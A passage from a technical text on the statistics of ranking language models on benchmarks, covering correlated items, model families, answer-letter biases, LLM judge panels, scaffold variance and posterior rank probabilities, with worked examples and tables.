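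*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) adjusts the uncertainty in each model's score for correlation between questions. Its benchmark tests advice on maintaining industrial equipment, with about 45 questions generated from each rule. The correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.90 across 30 models, so the design effect was about 40 and the 95% interval widened from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. The paper concludes that the benchmark cannot separate three leading models whose scores lie within one point of each other. This is probably right, since a one-point gap would be weak evidence even if the questions were independent. But ±7.5 points is the uncertainty in one model's score on new rules, and the difference between two models tested on the same rules could be estimated much more precisely.

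Kotawala measured the correlation of differences on MMLU-Pro, treating its 14 subjects as groups. For the nine pairs of neighbours among the top ten models, the median correlation was only 0.001. With about 859 questions per subject, even that gives a design effect of about 1.9. A few pairs had much higher values:

| Neighbours in the ranking | Gap | Correlation within subjects | Design effect | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Gap in clustered standard errors |
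|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th and 5th | 6.6 points | 0.036 | 31.5 | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| 5th and 6th | 1.9 points | 0.007 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 7th and 8th | 0.9 points | 0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8th and 9th | 0.9 points | 0.001 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The fourth model's large lead over the fifth comes mainly from certain subjects. With the grouping, six of the nine pairs fall short of Kotawala's threshold of 2.8 standard errors, compared with four without it.

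This correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger population. The tester needs it if the ranking is meant to apply to other subjects, because the fourth model's lead might disappear there. If the ranking is only about these 14, the differences between them are part of what the benchmark measures, so the tester should compute the variance within each subject and combine the results. The fourth model's lead would then be very clear.

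The result also depends on how the tester groups the items. When Kotawala divided them at random into 14 groups, four pairs missed the standard, as with no grouping. When the groups were four levels of difficulty, all nine pairs missed it. But nobody draws a benchmark by picking four difficulty levels at random, so the second result is weak evidence of how uncertain the ranking is.

Qiu shows the same danger on MATH-500. The benchmark has no information on which problems share a source, so Qiu grouped them by subject and difficulty level. When each simulated test consisted of all the problems from 12 of these groups, the design effect predicted that the standard deviation would increase by a factor of 3.1, and the measured factor was 2.9. When every simulated test had the same mix of subjects and levels, the ordinary interval had 99% coverage, so the increase had come from some tests having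 easier mixes of problems than others. The design effect fits any grouping that explains some of the variance, so a good fit doesn't show that the items have common sources.

### Related systems

Most systems on a public leaderboard for open-weight models descend from a small number of base models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the architecture of Llama 7B and found that they form six families. The hierarchical model, by contrast, treats each system's interaction with an item as a separate draw. The tester can allow for families by splitting the interaction in two:

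system-by-item = family-by-item + the system's own interaction with the item

When two systems from the same family answer the same items, the family's shared item effects cancel out of the difference between their scores, as does item difficulty. Suppose that families account for 0.02 of the 0.03 interaction variance in the worked example, and that averaging 20 answers per item reduces the rerun noise to 0.005. With 500 items and fixed checkpoints, the difference between two unrelated systems' scores then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.035/500), or 1.2 points, compared with √(2 × 0.015/500), or 0.8 points, for two systems from the same family.

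A paired comparison automatically accounts for the correlation between two systems' scores. Families of related systems cause more trouble when the tester uses all the systems together to estimate a quantity such as item difficulty or average ability. Suppose a leaderboard has 20 systems in four families of five, and the abilities of any two systems in a family have a correlation of 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 20 systems provide about as much information about average ability as five independent ones. An item that happens to suit a large family will also look easier than it is for systems in general.

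Models from the same family can have very similar item results. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), the results of a set of Qwen2.5 fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.90. Some of this correlation comes from differences in item difficulty, which affect unrelated models too.

Ali gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models from ten families to find out how the models resemble each other in ways that model ability and question difficulty don't explain. Each model answered every question four times, with the options moved to different letters each time. Ali calculated the correlations between questions across models and compared their eigenvalues with those from simulated models that differ only in one general skill. With the options in their original order, the second-largest eigenvalue was 49.9, higher than in at least 99% of the simulations. Models therefore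 tended to get certain questions right or wrong together for a reason other than general skill.

The reason was mostly that models preferred certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the answer options, the pattern followed the letter of the correct answer and hardly followed the question. Much of the pattern came from a single model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Without that model, the eigenvalue fell to 35.0, within the range the simulations could explain, though a weaker letter pattern remained.

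Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four orders, which removes lucky guesses from favoring one letter. A small excess over the one-skill simulations remained, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 under two versions of the simulation. The excess disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives. Later checks traced it mainly to two pairs of successive releases, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Of all 276 pairs, these two had the most similar errors after adjustment for skill.

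The overall excess is weak evidence, because it also disappears when the analysis leaves out questions with an unreadable reply. The top two of the 276 pairs were both successive releases, which is less likely to be chance. Ali did not test why the models in these pairs fail on the same questions, but shared training data is one possible reason.

A leaderboard's records can also show how much related entries have in common. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They divided the variance of the scores by benchmark, model architecture, contributor and type of tuning:

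| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Type of tuning | 1.9% |
| Interactions between these | 27.3% |
| Remainder | 15.0% |

Differences in difficulty between the six benchmarks do not affect the ranking if every model takes all of them. With those differences excluded, contributors account for about 15% of the remaining variance and architectures for about 7%. The contributor label identifies a person or company, but it also reflects training data, tuning methods and how well an entry is documented.

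Someone choosing a model to use should count this variance as real, because the contributor's tuning skill is part of what makes the model good, but someone comparing architectures should count it as error. In that comparison, ten fine-tunes by one skilled contributor are close to a single piece of evidence about their architecture, and treating them as ten independent pieces would make the error bars too narrow.

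### Interactions with a pattern

The formula interaction/N assumes that a system's strengths and weaknesses on different items are independent, so that they average out on a long benchmark. A preference for certain answers does not average out. Suppose a system does better by an amount d on items whose answer is "Yes", and worse by d on items whose answer is "No". The preference changes its score by:

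d × (share of "Yes" items − share of "No" items)

The score gap between a system that always answers "No" and one that always answers "Yes" depends on the balance between the answers, not on the number of items. The BBH task Navigation has 145 items with the answer "No" and 105 with the answer "Yes", so the two systems score 58% and 42%. Ten times as many items with the same balance would give the same 16-point gap.

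Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for such patterns in the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 BBH items. Their model is a Rasch model with an extra term:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model + easiness of the item − distance between them

The distance is measured on a two-dimensional map that gives every model and every item a position. The software fits these positions to the results, so items end up close together when the same models do unexpectedly well on them.

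Neighbouring items often had the same correct answer, although the software was not given the answers. In Navigation, the "Yes" and "No" items formed two separate groups. On another task, Web of Lies, one model got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while a second model did the reverse. Their scores of 49% and 51% make the models look similar.

Luo and colleagues then added a term for how well each model does on items with each possible correct answer. Removing the estimated effect of these answer preferences moved half of the models by 61 places or more. A small Phi-3 model and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model differed by just 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. The Phi model moved from rank 396 to 814 and the DeepSeek model from 344 to 97.

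The new ranking is not necessarily better. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues ranked 17 models on multiple-choice questions in two ways, by the answer letter and by the answer text to which each model gave the highest probability. The two rankings correlated at 0.98. Adjusting the letter-based ranking for letter preferences lowered the correlation to 0.88, so removing an estimated preference can also remove some real ability. Using equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" items is safer because an effect like the one in the formula then cancels without having to be estimated.

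The results contained patterns beyond answer preferences. Luo and colleagues hid some of the results for 100 of the models and predicted them. The map improved the predictions in all ten trials, even when the prediction model already had a separate term for each combination of task and answer.

### When extra grouping levels help

Analysts often address all these problems by adding levels to the hierarchical model, so that items need to be exchangeable only within their source and systems only within their family. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026) take this approach to MMLU in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, grouping questions into subjects and subjects into broader domains. The approach is right in principle, but an extra level helps only if the data can support it.

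Estimating the variance between groups requires enough groups. On SWE-bench, an estimate of the variance between repositories rests on 12 repositories, however many tasks each one has. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources and several problems from each. With 15 original questions, the error in the prediction for ten templates was usually between −11% and +16%. With six, it was between −38% and +20%. When there are too few groups, data from earlier evaluations can supplement them, and a Bayesian analysis can use those data as a prior. On SWE-bench, the results of three earlier submissions were nearly as useful as those of ten. But these predictions are for a typical system, and a new system may differ a good deal from the prior, because the correlation within repositories ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for most submissions.

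The tester also can't separate the family effect from the system effect if each family on a leaderboard has only one member. *AI Cartography* treats its estimates for complex interactions as descriptive only, because many combinations of architecture, contributor and tuning never occur in its data. One version of its analysis lets both the average score and the effect of model size vary between groups. When that version also estimated the correlation between the two, the fit became singular, which means that the data could not determine all the variances and correlations. Merged models are also hard to group because they have two or more parents and so belong to several families.

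A shared group effect cannot represent every relationship between items. Lin and colleagues use a consequence of de Finetti's theorem as a check. If a sequence of items can be extended indefinitely and remain exchangeable, the covariance between any two of them is zero or positive. A shared group effect also makes the items' results more alike. But a preference for "Yes" makes results less alike on items with different answers, because a system that gains on the "Yes" items loses on the "No" items. Grouping all the Navigation items together would miss this, so the tester has to include the correct answer in the model.

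A narrower interval does not show that the extra level has worked. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a narrower interval from a Bayesian model with random item effects than from clustered standard errors on the same data. The paper attributes the difference to the Bayesian model's assumption that items are exchangeable, which the clustered method does not need, and to the software's use of an approximation that understates uncertainty in small samples.

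When a benchmark has only one or two sources, its scores can't show how much sources vary. Without outside data, the tester has to limit the claim to those sources or collect items from more sources. This need not make the test longer. In Qiu's experiment, taking the 100 problems from 50 templates instead of 10 reduced the standard deviation from 9.2 to 3.9 points.

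## Prompts, judges and scaffolds

A benchmark can draw its items from hundreds of sources and still use one prompt template, one scaffold and one language model as judge for all of them. The results then don't show how scores would change with a different prompt, scaffold or judge.

Suppose that every system answers with the same prompt. If the wording makes the items harder for all systems alike, the ranking stays the same. If it suits some items better than others, the effect joins the item variance and shrinks as the number of items grows. But if it suits one system better than another, that system's score rises on the whole benchmark, and the tester can't tell the advantage from ability. For two released models that answer the same N items:

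variance of the difference = 2 × ((interaction + rerun)/N + system-by-prompt)

The tester sees only the part with N in it. The table below uses the interaction variance of 0.03 and rerun noise of 0.10 from the worked example, and assumes a system-by-prompt effect with a standard deviation of 2 points:

| Items | Apparent standard error | Actual standard error | Coverage of the apparent 95% interval |
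|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.3 points | 3.6 points | 78% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 2.9 points | 37% |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 2.8 points | 13% |

More items make the interval narrower, but they hardly reduce the error.

Messing simulated this problem with prompts, judges and temperatures. With one randomly chosen setting of each, 95% intervals contained the true average 45% of the time with 20 items and only 5% of the time with 2,000. Using three prompts and including their variance raised coverage to about 52%. Adding three judges raised it to about 84%, and adding three temperatures brought it close to 95%. Messing gave prompts, judges and temperatures similar variances to make each step's effect visible, so these percentages don't estimate coverage on real benchmarks.

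Developers can exploit a facet that a benchmark leaves out by trying several configurations and reporting the best result. If they try ten equally good configurations, the best result will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. In Messing's simulation, which used variances from a study of political texts rated from 1 to 5, reporting the best of ten raised the score by 0.26. Averaging over five prompts and three judges cut this gain by 46%.

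### Large and small components

Messing's study of safety judgments crossed all of these facets. Four AI models responded to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard. After excluding three refusals, the study used the remaining 141 responses as items. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) classified every response as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instruction and three temperatures. Each combination was repeated eight times, which produced 50,760 judgments.

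The item-by-judge interaction made up 44% of the variance (87% on the log-odds scale). Rerun noise made up another 28% and differences between responses 18%. The disagreement came mainly from about 6% of the responses, so the estimate depends on eight or nine borderline cases. Leaving out each judge in turn put the interaction's share between 33% and 45%, so the estimate doesn't depend on any one judge.

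A tester with a single judge can't separate this interaction from differences between the responses. Messing calculates that using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance of the estimated safety rate. Adding responses would also reduce the variance, as long as each judge's disagreements are unrelated from one response to the next. But a judge might be lenient towards everything one of the four models writes. Messing's equation has no term for such leniency and counts it as item-by-judge interaction, even though adding responses wouldn't remove it from a ranking of the models.

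Messing's MMLU results show that small variance components can matter a lot. Three models answered 200 questions using five prompt wordings and three temperatures, with eight runs per combination. The wording effect shared by all models accounted for 0.5% of the variance, and the prompt-by-model interaction for 1.5%. Yet the ordinary standard error from a single configuration was 57% smaller than one that allowed for these effects.

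Messing's variance components explain the gap. The total variance of one answer was 0.144. Averaging over 200 questions and eight repeats reduces the parts that vary from question to question to about 0.0006. The two prompt components total about 0.003, and this averaging does not reduce them when only one prompt wording is used. The prompt components therefore account for 2% of the variance of an answer but more than 80% of the variance of a score.

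When two models are compared, any effect of prompt wording that they share cancels out. The prompt-by-model interaction remains, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for each model. This estimate comes from only three models, and the wording had little effect on two of them, so it may not be typical.

Messing also checked how often the intervals contained the average over all configurations. The ordinary intervals contained it 93% of the time on MMLU, 80% on the safety test and 49% on the ratings of political texts. Intervals that included the extra variance contained it 93% of the time on all three. This check is lenient because the average came from the same items, so the choice of items could not cause any error, yet the intervals were wide enough to cover such error. Their coverage for new items would be lower.

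The shortfall on the safety test is more likely to come from effects that move all the responses together than from the item-by-judge interaction, which is Messing's explanation. With one judge, that interaction already widens the spread between items, which widens the interval. In a simulation based on the same data, the prompt-by-judge interaction accounted for 46% of the variance that a developer could exploit, and differences in the judges' average strictness accounted for 32%.

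### Judges with different standards

Zhu and colleagues examined such differences in strictness in their study of MT-Bench, in which five models answered the questions and also graded all the answers. In their equation, each judge has an offset, the amount by which its grades lie above or below the average of the panel. For n questions, m answers per question and K randomly chosen judges from the panel of five:

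variance of the score = question/n + answer/(n × m) + residual/(n × m × K) + (judge/K) × (5 − K)/4

The last term does not contain n, so adding questions does not change it. Judge variance made up only 18% to 29% of the variance of a single grade, depending on the model. But with 80 questions, one answer to each and one judge, judge variance made up more than 94% of the variance of the score.

A judge that is equally strict with every system doesn't affect their order. These judges were not. The table gives the lead of Gemini 3 Flash over two other models, on MT-Bench's scale from 1 to 10:

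| Judge | Lead over Qwen 2.5 7B | Lead over GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.11 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.72 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.69 | 0.19 |

Only GPT-5.2 ranked itself ahead of Gemini. Qwen ranked itself tied for first, while the other four judges ranked it last. Both results are consistent with judges favoring their own answers, a bias other researchers have also found.

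If all five judges grade every answer, the offsets cancel, but each answer then needs five grades. Zhu and colleagues propose CyclicJudge, in which the judges take turns. The first judge grades the first answer, the second grades the next, and the cycle restarts after the fifth. Each judge grades a fifth of the answers, and the offsets add up to zero over the panel by definition, so they cancel in the average. The tester needs no more grades than with a single judge. If each question gets only one grade, the cycle runs across the questions, and the tester should shuffle them first so that no judge gets mostly one kind.

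The table compares four ways to spend five grades per question. The middle column leaves out the variance between questions, which is the same for all of them. The last column shows how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice in 5,000 random subsamples of the data:

| Plan | Remaining variance | Different top model |
|---|---|---|
| One judge grades five answers | judge + (answer + residual)/(5n) | 51% |
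| A random judge grades each of five answers | (answer + judge + residual)/(5n) | 33% |
| All five judges grade one answer | (5 × answer + residual)/(5n) | 27% |
| The judges take turns over five answers | (answer + residual)/(5n) | 20% |

On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health conversations, using a single judge was the only one of the four plans that changed the top model, which it did in 20% of subsamples. Four of the five judges ranked the models identically, so there was little for rotating judges to correct.

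Rotation cancels only each judge's average offset. A judge's leniency on particular questions stays in the residual, and a bias that all five judges share stays in the score. The comparison can't reveal a shared bias, because it uses the panel's own ranking as the correct one. The five judges were also the five competitors, so each system had one judge that might favor it. A sixth system would have no such judge and could be at a disadvantage.

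### Models and the scaffolds around them

How to treat an agent's scaffold depends on what is being ranked. Someone buying a complete agent wants to rank combinations of model and scaffold, so an advantage that a model has in only one scaffold is part of the quality being measured. That advantage counts as error for someone comparing the models themselves.

Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of both rankings from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which a group at Princeton University runs. It contains 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, and each benchmark uses two or three of the 13 scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues count the same language model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. They fitted this equation to each benchmark by Bayesian methods:

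log-odds of success = mean + task + model + scaffold + task-by-model + task-by-scaffold + model-by-scaffold

With n tasks and a scaffolds, the generalisability coefficient for ranking models is:

reliability for models = model / (model + task-by-model/n + model-by-scaffold/a + remainder/(n × a))

For complete systems, the scaffold and model-by-scaffold variances move into the numerator:

reliability for systems = signal / (signal + (task-by-model + task-by-scaffold + remainder)/n)

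signal = model + scaffold + model-by-scaffold

The reliability for systems was between 0.935 and 0.994 on the nine benchmarks, and the reliability for models between 0.148 and 0.841. As n grows without limit, every term divided by n goes to zero, but the model-by-scaffold term stays. The reliability for models therefore has a ceiling:

ceiling = model / (model + model-by-scaffold/a)

The table gives the results for five of the benchmarks:

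| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

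The gain on τ-bench Airline, 0.097, is the largest of the nine. Adding scaffolds could help much more. The reported coefficients appear to describe a test with one scaffold, since they nearly equal a separate measure of how well two scaffolds agree on the models' order. If so, the ceiling of 0.153 for Online-Mind2Web implies that the model-by-scaffold variance is about 5.5 times the variance between models. Testing every model in ten scaffolds would raise the ceiling to 1/(1 + 0.55), or about 0.65.

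These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark has few scaffolds. The 95% interval for the agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The estimates also depend on the prior, since scaffolds account for 19% of the variance on GAIA in the Bayesian analysis but only 3% in a maximum-likelihood fit of the same equation. This variance counts as signal in the reliability for systems, which would still be at least 0.95 with the lower figure because GAIA has 165 tasks to average over. The contrast between systems and models is therefore more certain than the exact coefficient for models on any one benchmark.

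A low coefficient can also mean that the models are similar. The same benchmark would rank a more varied group of models more reliably, because the variance between models would be larger.

### Pooling benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues also fitted one equation to all nine benchmarks to estimate how well a ranking would carry over to other kinds of agent task. In this analysis, a model's special strength on one benchmark counts as error. With the same total number of tasks, projected reliability rises from 0.44 when the tasks come from a single benchmark to 0.75 when they come from all nine.

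The estimated variances are 0.61 between models, 0.27 for the model-by-benchmark interaction, 0.13 for model-by-scaffold, and 0.30 for the interaction of all three. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, a single benchmark would have a reliability of 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or 0.47. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which raises reliability to 0.76. Adding benchmarks doesn't reduce the model-by-scaffold variance, so even an unlimited number would raise reliability only to 0.82.

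Hardy and colleagues checked the pooled estimates against results on four other agent benchmarks. Two of these overlap with benchmarks on the leaderboard, so they removed the overlapping benchmark before estimating the models' abilities. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. The average τ was 0.79 for the estimated abilities and 0.46 for the models' plain average scores. If there are no ties, these values mean that about 89% and 73% of the pairs were in the same order.

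The estimated abilities agreed better on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons included only six or seven models and the fourth included 20. Every 95% interval for the improvement included zero. It is also unclear how much the scaffold terms contributed to the improvement, because the equation also corrects for the models not all being tested on the same benchmarks. A plain average favors models tested on easier ones.

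*Safety Under Scaffolding* gives a less certain answer for safety benchmarks. It tested six models directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark. This 0.5% is an average effect across models, which doesn't change their order, but individual models can respond differently to the same scaffold. One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model. On the sycophancy benchmark, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

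The map-reduce scaffold also changed the questions. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing on the parts, so the copies answered open questions. In a separate experiment, switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks, although the scoring method changed too. Some of the apparent scaffold effect may therefore come from the question format.

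The interval for the study's reliability coefficient of 0.251 runs from 0 to 0.879, so the true value could be higher than the reliability for models on any of Hardy and colleagues' nine benchmarks.

### Random draws or deliberate choices

All these coefficients treat scaffolds as random draws from a population. A fixed effect is instead the effect of one particular condition, and the conclusions apply only to the conditions tested. Whether an effect is treated as random or fixed can determine how much error a test appears to have.

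Zhu and colleagues, for example, treat the offsets of their five MT-Bench judges as fixed. If all five grade every answer, the judge term in their formula is zero because no judge is missing from the panel. But if the five are a sample from a larger population of judges, another five would give a different average. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge variance within the panel was 0.947, so the average of five such judges has a variance of 0.947/4, or 0.24, and a standard deviation of about half a point. This extra uncertainty matters only if the score is supposed to hold for other judges.

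Conditions can be treated as random only if they are exchangeable with those to which the tester wants to generalise and there are enough of them to estimate a variance. Scaffolds often meet neither requirement. Most benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Two scaffolds chosen for their differences may vary more than typical ones, but benchmark makers also choose scaffolds that work well, which may make them more alike than the ones people use. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that the scaffolds are selected, and the data can't show which effect is larger.

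Even two randomly drawn scaffolds would give little information about how much scaffolds vary. With two normally distributed values, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the observed one. Pooling all 13 scaffolds helps, but the interval for the between-scaffold standard deviation in that analysis still runs from 0.06 to 1.74 log-odds.

As a compromise, Messing treats each judge's average strictness as a fixed effect, because judges are deliberate choices with no obvious population behind them, but treats the item-by-judge interaction as random. With 141 items, we can estimate fairly precisely how much these three judges disagree, but not how much three others would. To test this, Messing had nine judges, in groups of three, classify the same 24 responses. The item-by-judge share was 24% for the original group, 28% for three open-weight models and 61%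 for three leading closed models. The large interaction was therefore not simply due to a weak judge in the original group. But the share depended heavily on which judges were in the group, so none of the three estimates applies to judges in general.

It is more reasonable to treat prompts as random, because a tester can write many wordings of the same instruction. The result still depends on which wordings are included in the population. Messing used a language model to write the alternative wordings and warns that they may be more alike than wordings by different researchers would be, so the estimated prompt variance is a lower bound. Changing the format can have far larger effects. Messing cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues (2024) in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points.

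When a facet has only two or three levels, treating them as fixed effects is usually safer. The tester can report the ranking separately for each prompt, judge or scaffold, using paired standard errors within each one. If the same system leads clearly every time, its lead doesn't depend on the choice among the tested conditions. If the leader changes, as it did with the judges on MT-Bench, the tester should name the condition in the claim. A claim about untested conditions needs more levels, chosen to represent the conditions people will use.

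## From variance components to a ranking

A fitted hierarchical model does not yet contain a ranking. It contains thousands of posterior draws, and each draw is one complete set of values for the variances and random effects. The tester turns the draws into a ranking in five steps:

1. Fix the claim.
2. Decide which terms of the equation count as a system's quality under that claim and which count as error.
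3. Compute each system's quality in every draw.
4. Rank the systems within each draw.
5. Summarise the ranks over all draws.

In the second step, the tester keeps the fitted equation and changes only which effects to add up. For a claim about released models, the tester adds the training-seed and checkpoint effects to the system effect, because they are part of the model a buyer gets. For a claim about training recipes, the tester ranks the system effects alone. With one training run per recipe, the data can't separate the system effects from random variation in training, so the prior determines much of the uncertainty. If the claim is only about the items in the benchmark, the tester also adds the system's average interaction with those items.

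Hardy and colleagues make this choice for their agent benchmarks. To rank models on one benchmark, they in every draw add each model's general effect to its effect on that benchmark. They use the general effect alone to rank models across benchmarks.

If the ranking is in percentages, the third step requires the tester to simulate items in each draw, convert each item's log-odds to a probability, and then average the probabilities. For example, if a system's log-odds are 2 on half of the items and 0 on the other half, its success rates are 88% and 50%, which average 69%. Averaging the log-odds first and converting the result, 1, would give 73%.

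### An example with three systems

The table shows ten invented draws of the accuracy of three systems, in percent. A real analysis would use thousands.

| Draw | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 64 | 60 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 66 | 64 | 62 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 63 | 64 | 59 | B, A, C |
| 4 | 67 | 65 | 61 | A, B, C |
| 5 | 64 | 62 | 63 | A, C, B |
| 6 | 66 | 65 | 60 | A, B, C |
| 7 | 65 | 66 | 62 | B, A, C |
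| 8 | 64 | 63 | 61 | A, B, C |
| 9 | 68 | 66 | 64 | A, B, C |
| 10 | 63 | 61 | 60 | A, B, C |

A beats B in eight draws, B beats C in nine, and A beats C in all ten. The probability that A is better than B is therefore 80%, given the model and the prior. The full order A, B, C occurs in seven draws, so its probability is 70%. A tester who publishes several statements together should count the draws in which all of them hold, because the probability that all are true can be well below the probability of each one.

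Counting how often each system takes each place gives the rank probabilities:

| System | First | Second | Third | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1–2 |
| B | 20% | 70% | 10% | 1–3 |
| C | 0% | 10% | 90% | 2–3 |

Some readers only need to know whether a system is in the top K. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) sorts systems into those certainly in the top K, those certainly outside it, and those the data leave unresolved. With K = 2 and a threshold of 95%, A is in the top two, while B and C are unresolved.

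The same threshold separates A from C but doesn't separate B from either. The systems don't divide into tiers, because B would belong to both, so the tester can instead list two overlapping groups, A with B and B with C. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) puts systems in one tier if their rank intervals all include the same rank. Here all three intervals include second place, so that rule would put all three systems in one tier and hide the difference between A and C, the clearest result in the table.

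To show that two systems are equal for practical purposes, the tester has to specify how small a difference is unimportant. Failing to separate them is not enough. If differences under 1.5 points are unimportant, the probability that A and B are practically equal is only 50%, because they are that close in five of the ten draws. *SELU* (2025), a benchmark of language tasks from software engineering, reports separate probabilities that one model is better, equivalent or worse, and draws a conclusion only if one of these reaches 95%.

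The probability that A is better also differs from the probability that A would win a new test, because a new test adds its own noise. Suppose the posterior puts A 3.3 points ahead with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that A is better with 95% probability. If noise in the new test's difference has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 2.3²) = 3.0 points, and A would win only 86% of the time. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to find the smallest true difference that would reappear in 80% of new experiments.

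Their results also show that such a probability can apply to only a narrow set of conditions. They compared methods for training models that estimate their own uncertainty. On simulated data with 30 training examples, one method had a 98.6% probability of being better than another. With 50 examples, the probability that the other method was better rounded to 100%.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show a tie

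In the ten draws, A ranges from 63% to 68% and C from 59% to 64%. The ranges overlap, but A is ahead in every draw because the difficulty of the shared items raises or lowers both accuracies together. It is therefore too strict to say, as Stanford AIMS Lab does, that a leaderboard cannot support a comparison when the 95% intervals overlap.

If two systems' 95% intervals have the usual form (score ± 1.96 standard errors) and don't overlap, the difference between the systems must be significant at the 5% level, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two systems' standard errors. Yet *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which ranks systems that identify the meaning of a word in context, states that systems with separate intervals often did not differ significantly in a paired test. A correction for multiple comparisons or a different kind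 of interval could explain this, but shared item difficulty could not.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compares coding models by their differences on the same 100 tasks and finds four tiers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 9.7, so the benchmark puts both in the top tier. The p-value is 0.20, which with a flat prior corresponds to a probability of about 90% that Opus is better. For someone choosing between the two models, that probability is more useful than calling them tied.

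Pairing does not always reveal more differences. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests 28 models on Australian clinical policy, separates 155 of the 378 model pairs by checking whether intervals overlap and 154 by paired tests. The paired tests include Holm's correction, which tightens the significance threshold to account for the number of tests. The correction probably cancelled most of what pairing gained.

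### Systems tested on unequal amounts of data

When all scores have the same standard error, shrinkage moves each one the same fraction of the way towards the average, so it leaves the order unchanged. The order can change when some systems have answered fewer items.

Suppose systems average 64%, with a true standard deviation of 3 points between them. System D gets 70% on 100 items and system E gets 68% on 1,000. With one answer per item, their squared standard errors are 21 and 2.2 (in squared percentage points), so the partial-pooling weights are 9/(9 + 21) = 0.30 and 9/(9 + 2.2) = 0.80:

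| System | Items | Score | Weight on own score | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 70% | 0.30 | 65.8% |
| E | 1,000 | 68% | 0.80 | 67.2% |

E overtakes D because D's score of 70% comes from only 100 items and is more likely to include a lot of luck. The new order is still uncertain. If the errors are independent, the probability that E is better is about 69%.

A tester who publishes the shrunken order should show the number of items beside each system, so readers can see why a system with a higher score ranks lower. If D's 100 items are among E's 1,000, the tester should also compare the two systems on those 100 alone. A large lead for D there would be evidence that its score was not just due to easy items.

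### A decision study with 5,000 answers per system

The variance components can also help plan a test before anyone pays for it. The earlier worked example had an interaction variance of 0.03, a checkpoint variance of 0.0001 and rerun noise of 0.10. With one run of one checkpoint on 500 items, the difference between two systems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Suppose the tester can now afford 5,000 answers per system. The table applies the same variance formula to four ways of spending them, with each column showing a source's contribution to the variance of the difference:

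| Design | Interaction | Checkpoint | Rerun noise | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items × 10 runs | 0.00012 | 0.00020 | 0.00004 | 1.9 points |
| 5,000 items × 1 run | 0.00001 | 0.00020 | 0.00004 | 1.6 points |
| 500 items × 5 checkpoints × 2 runs | 0.00012 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 items × 5 checkpoints × 1 run | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 1.2 points |

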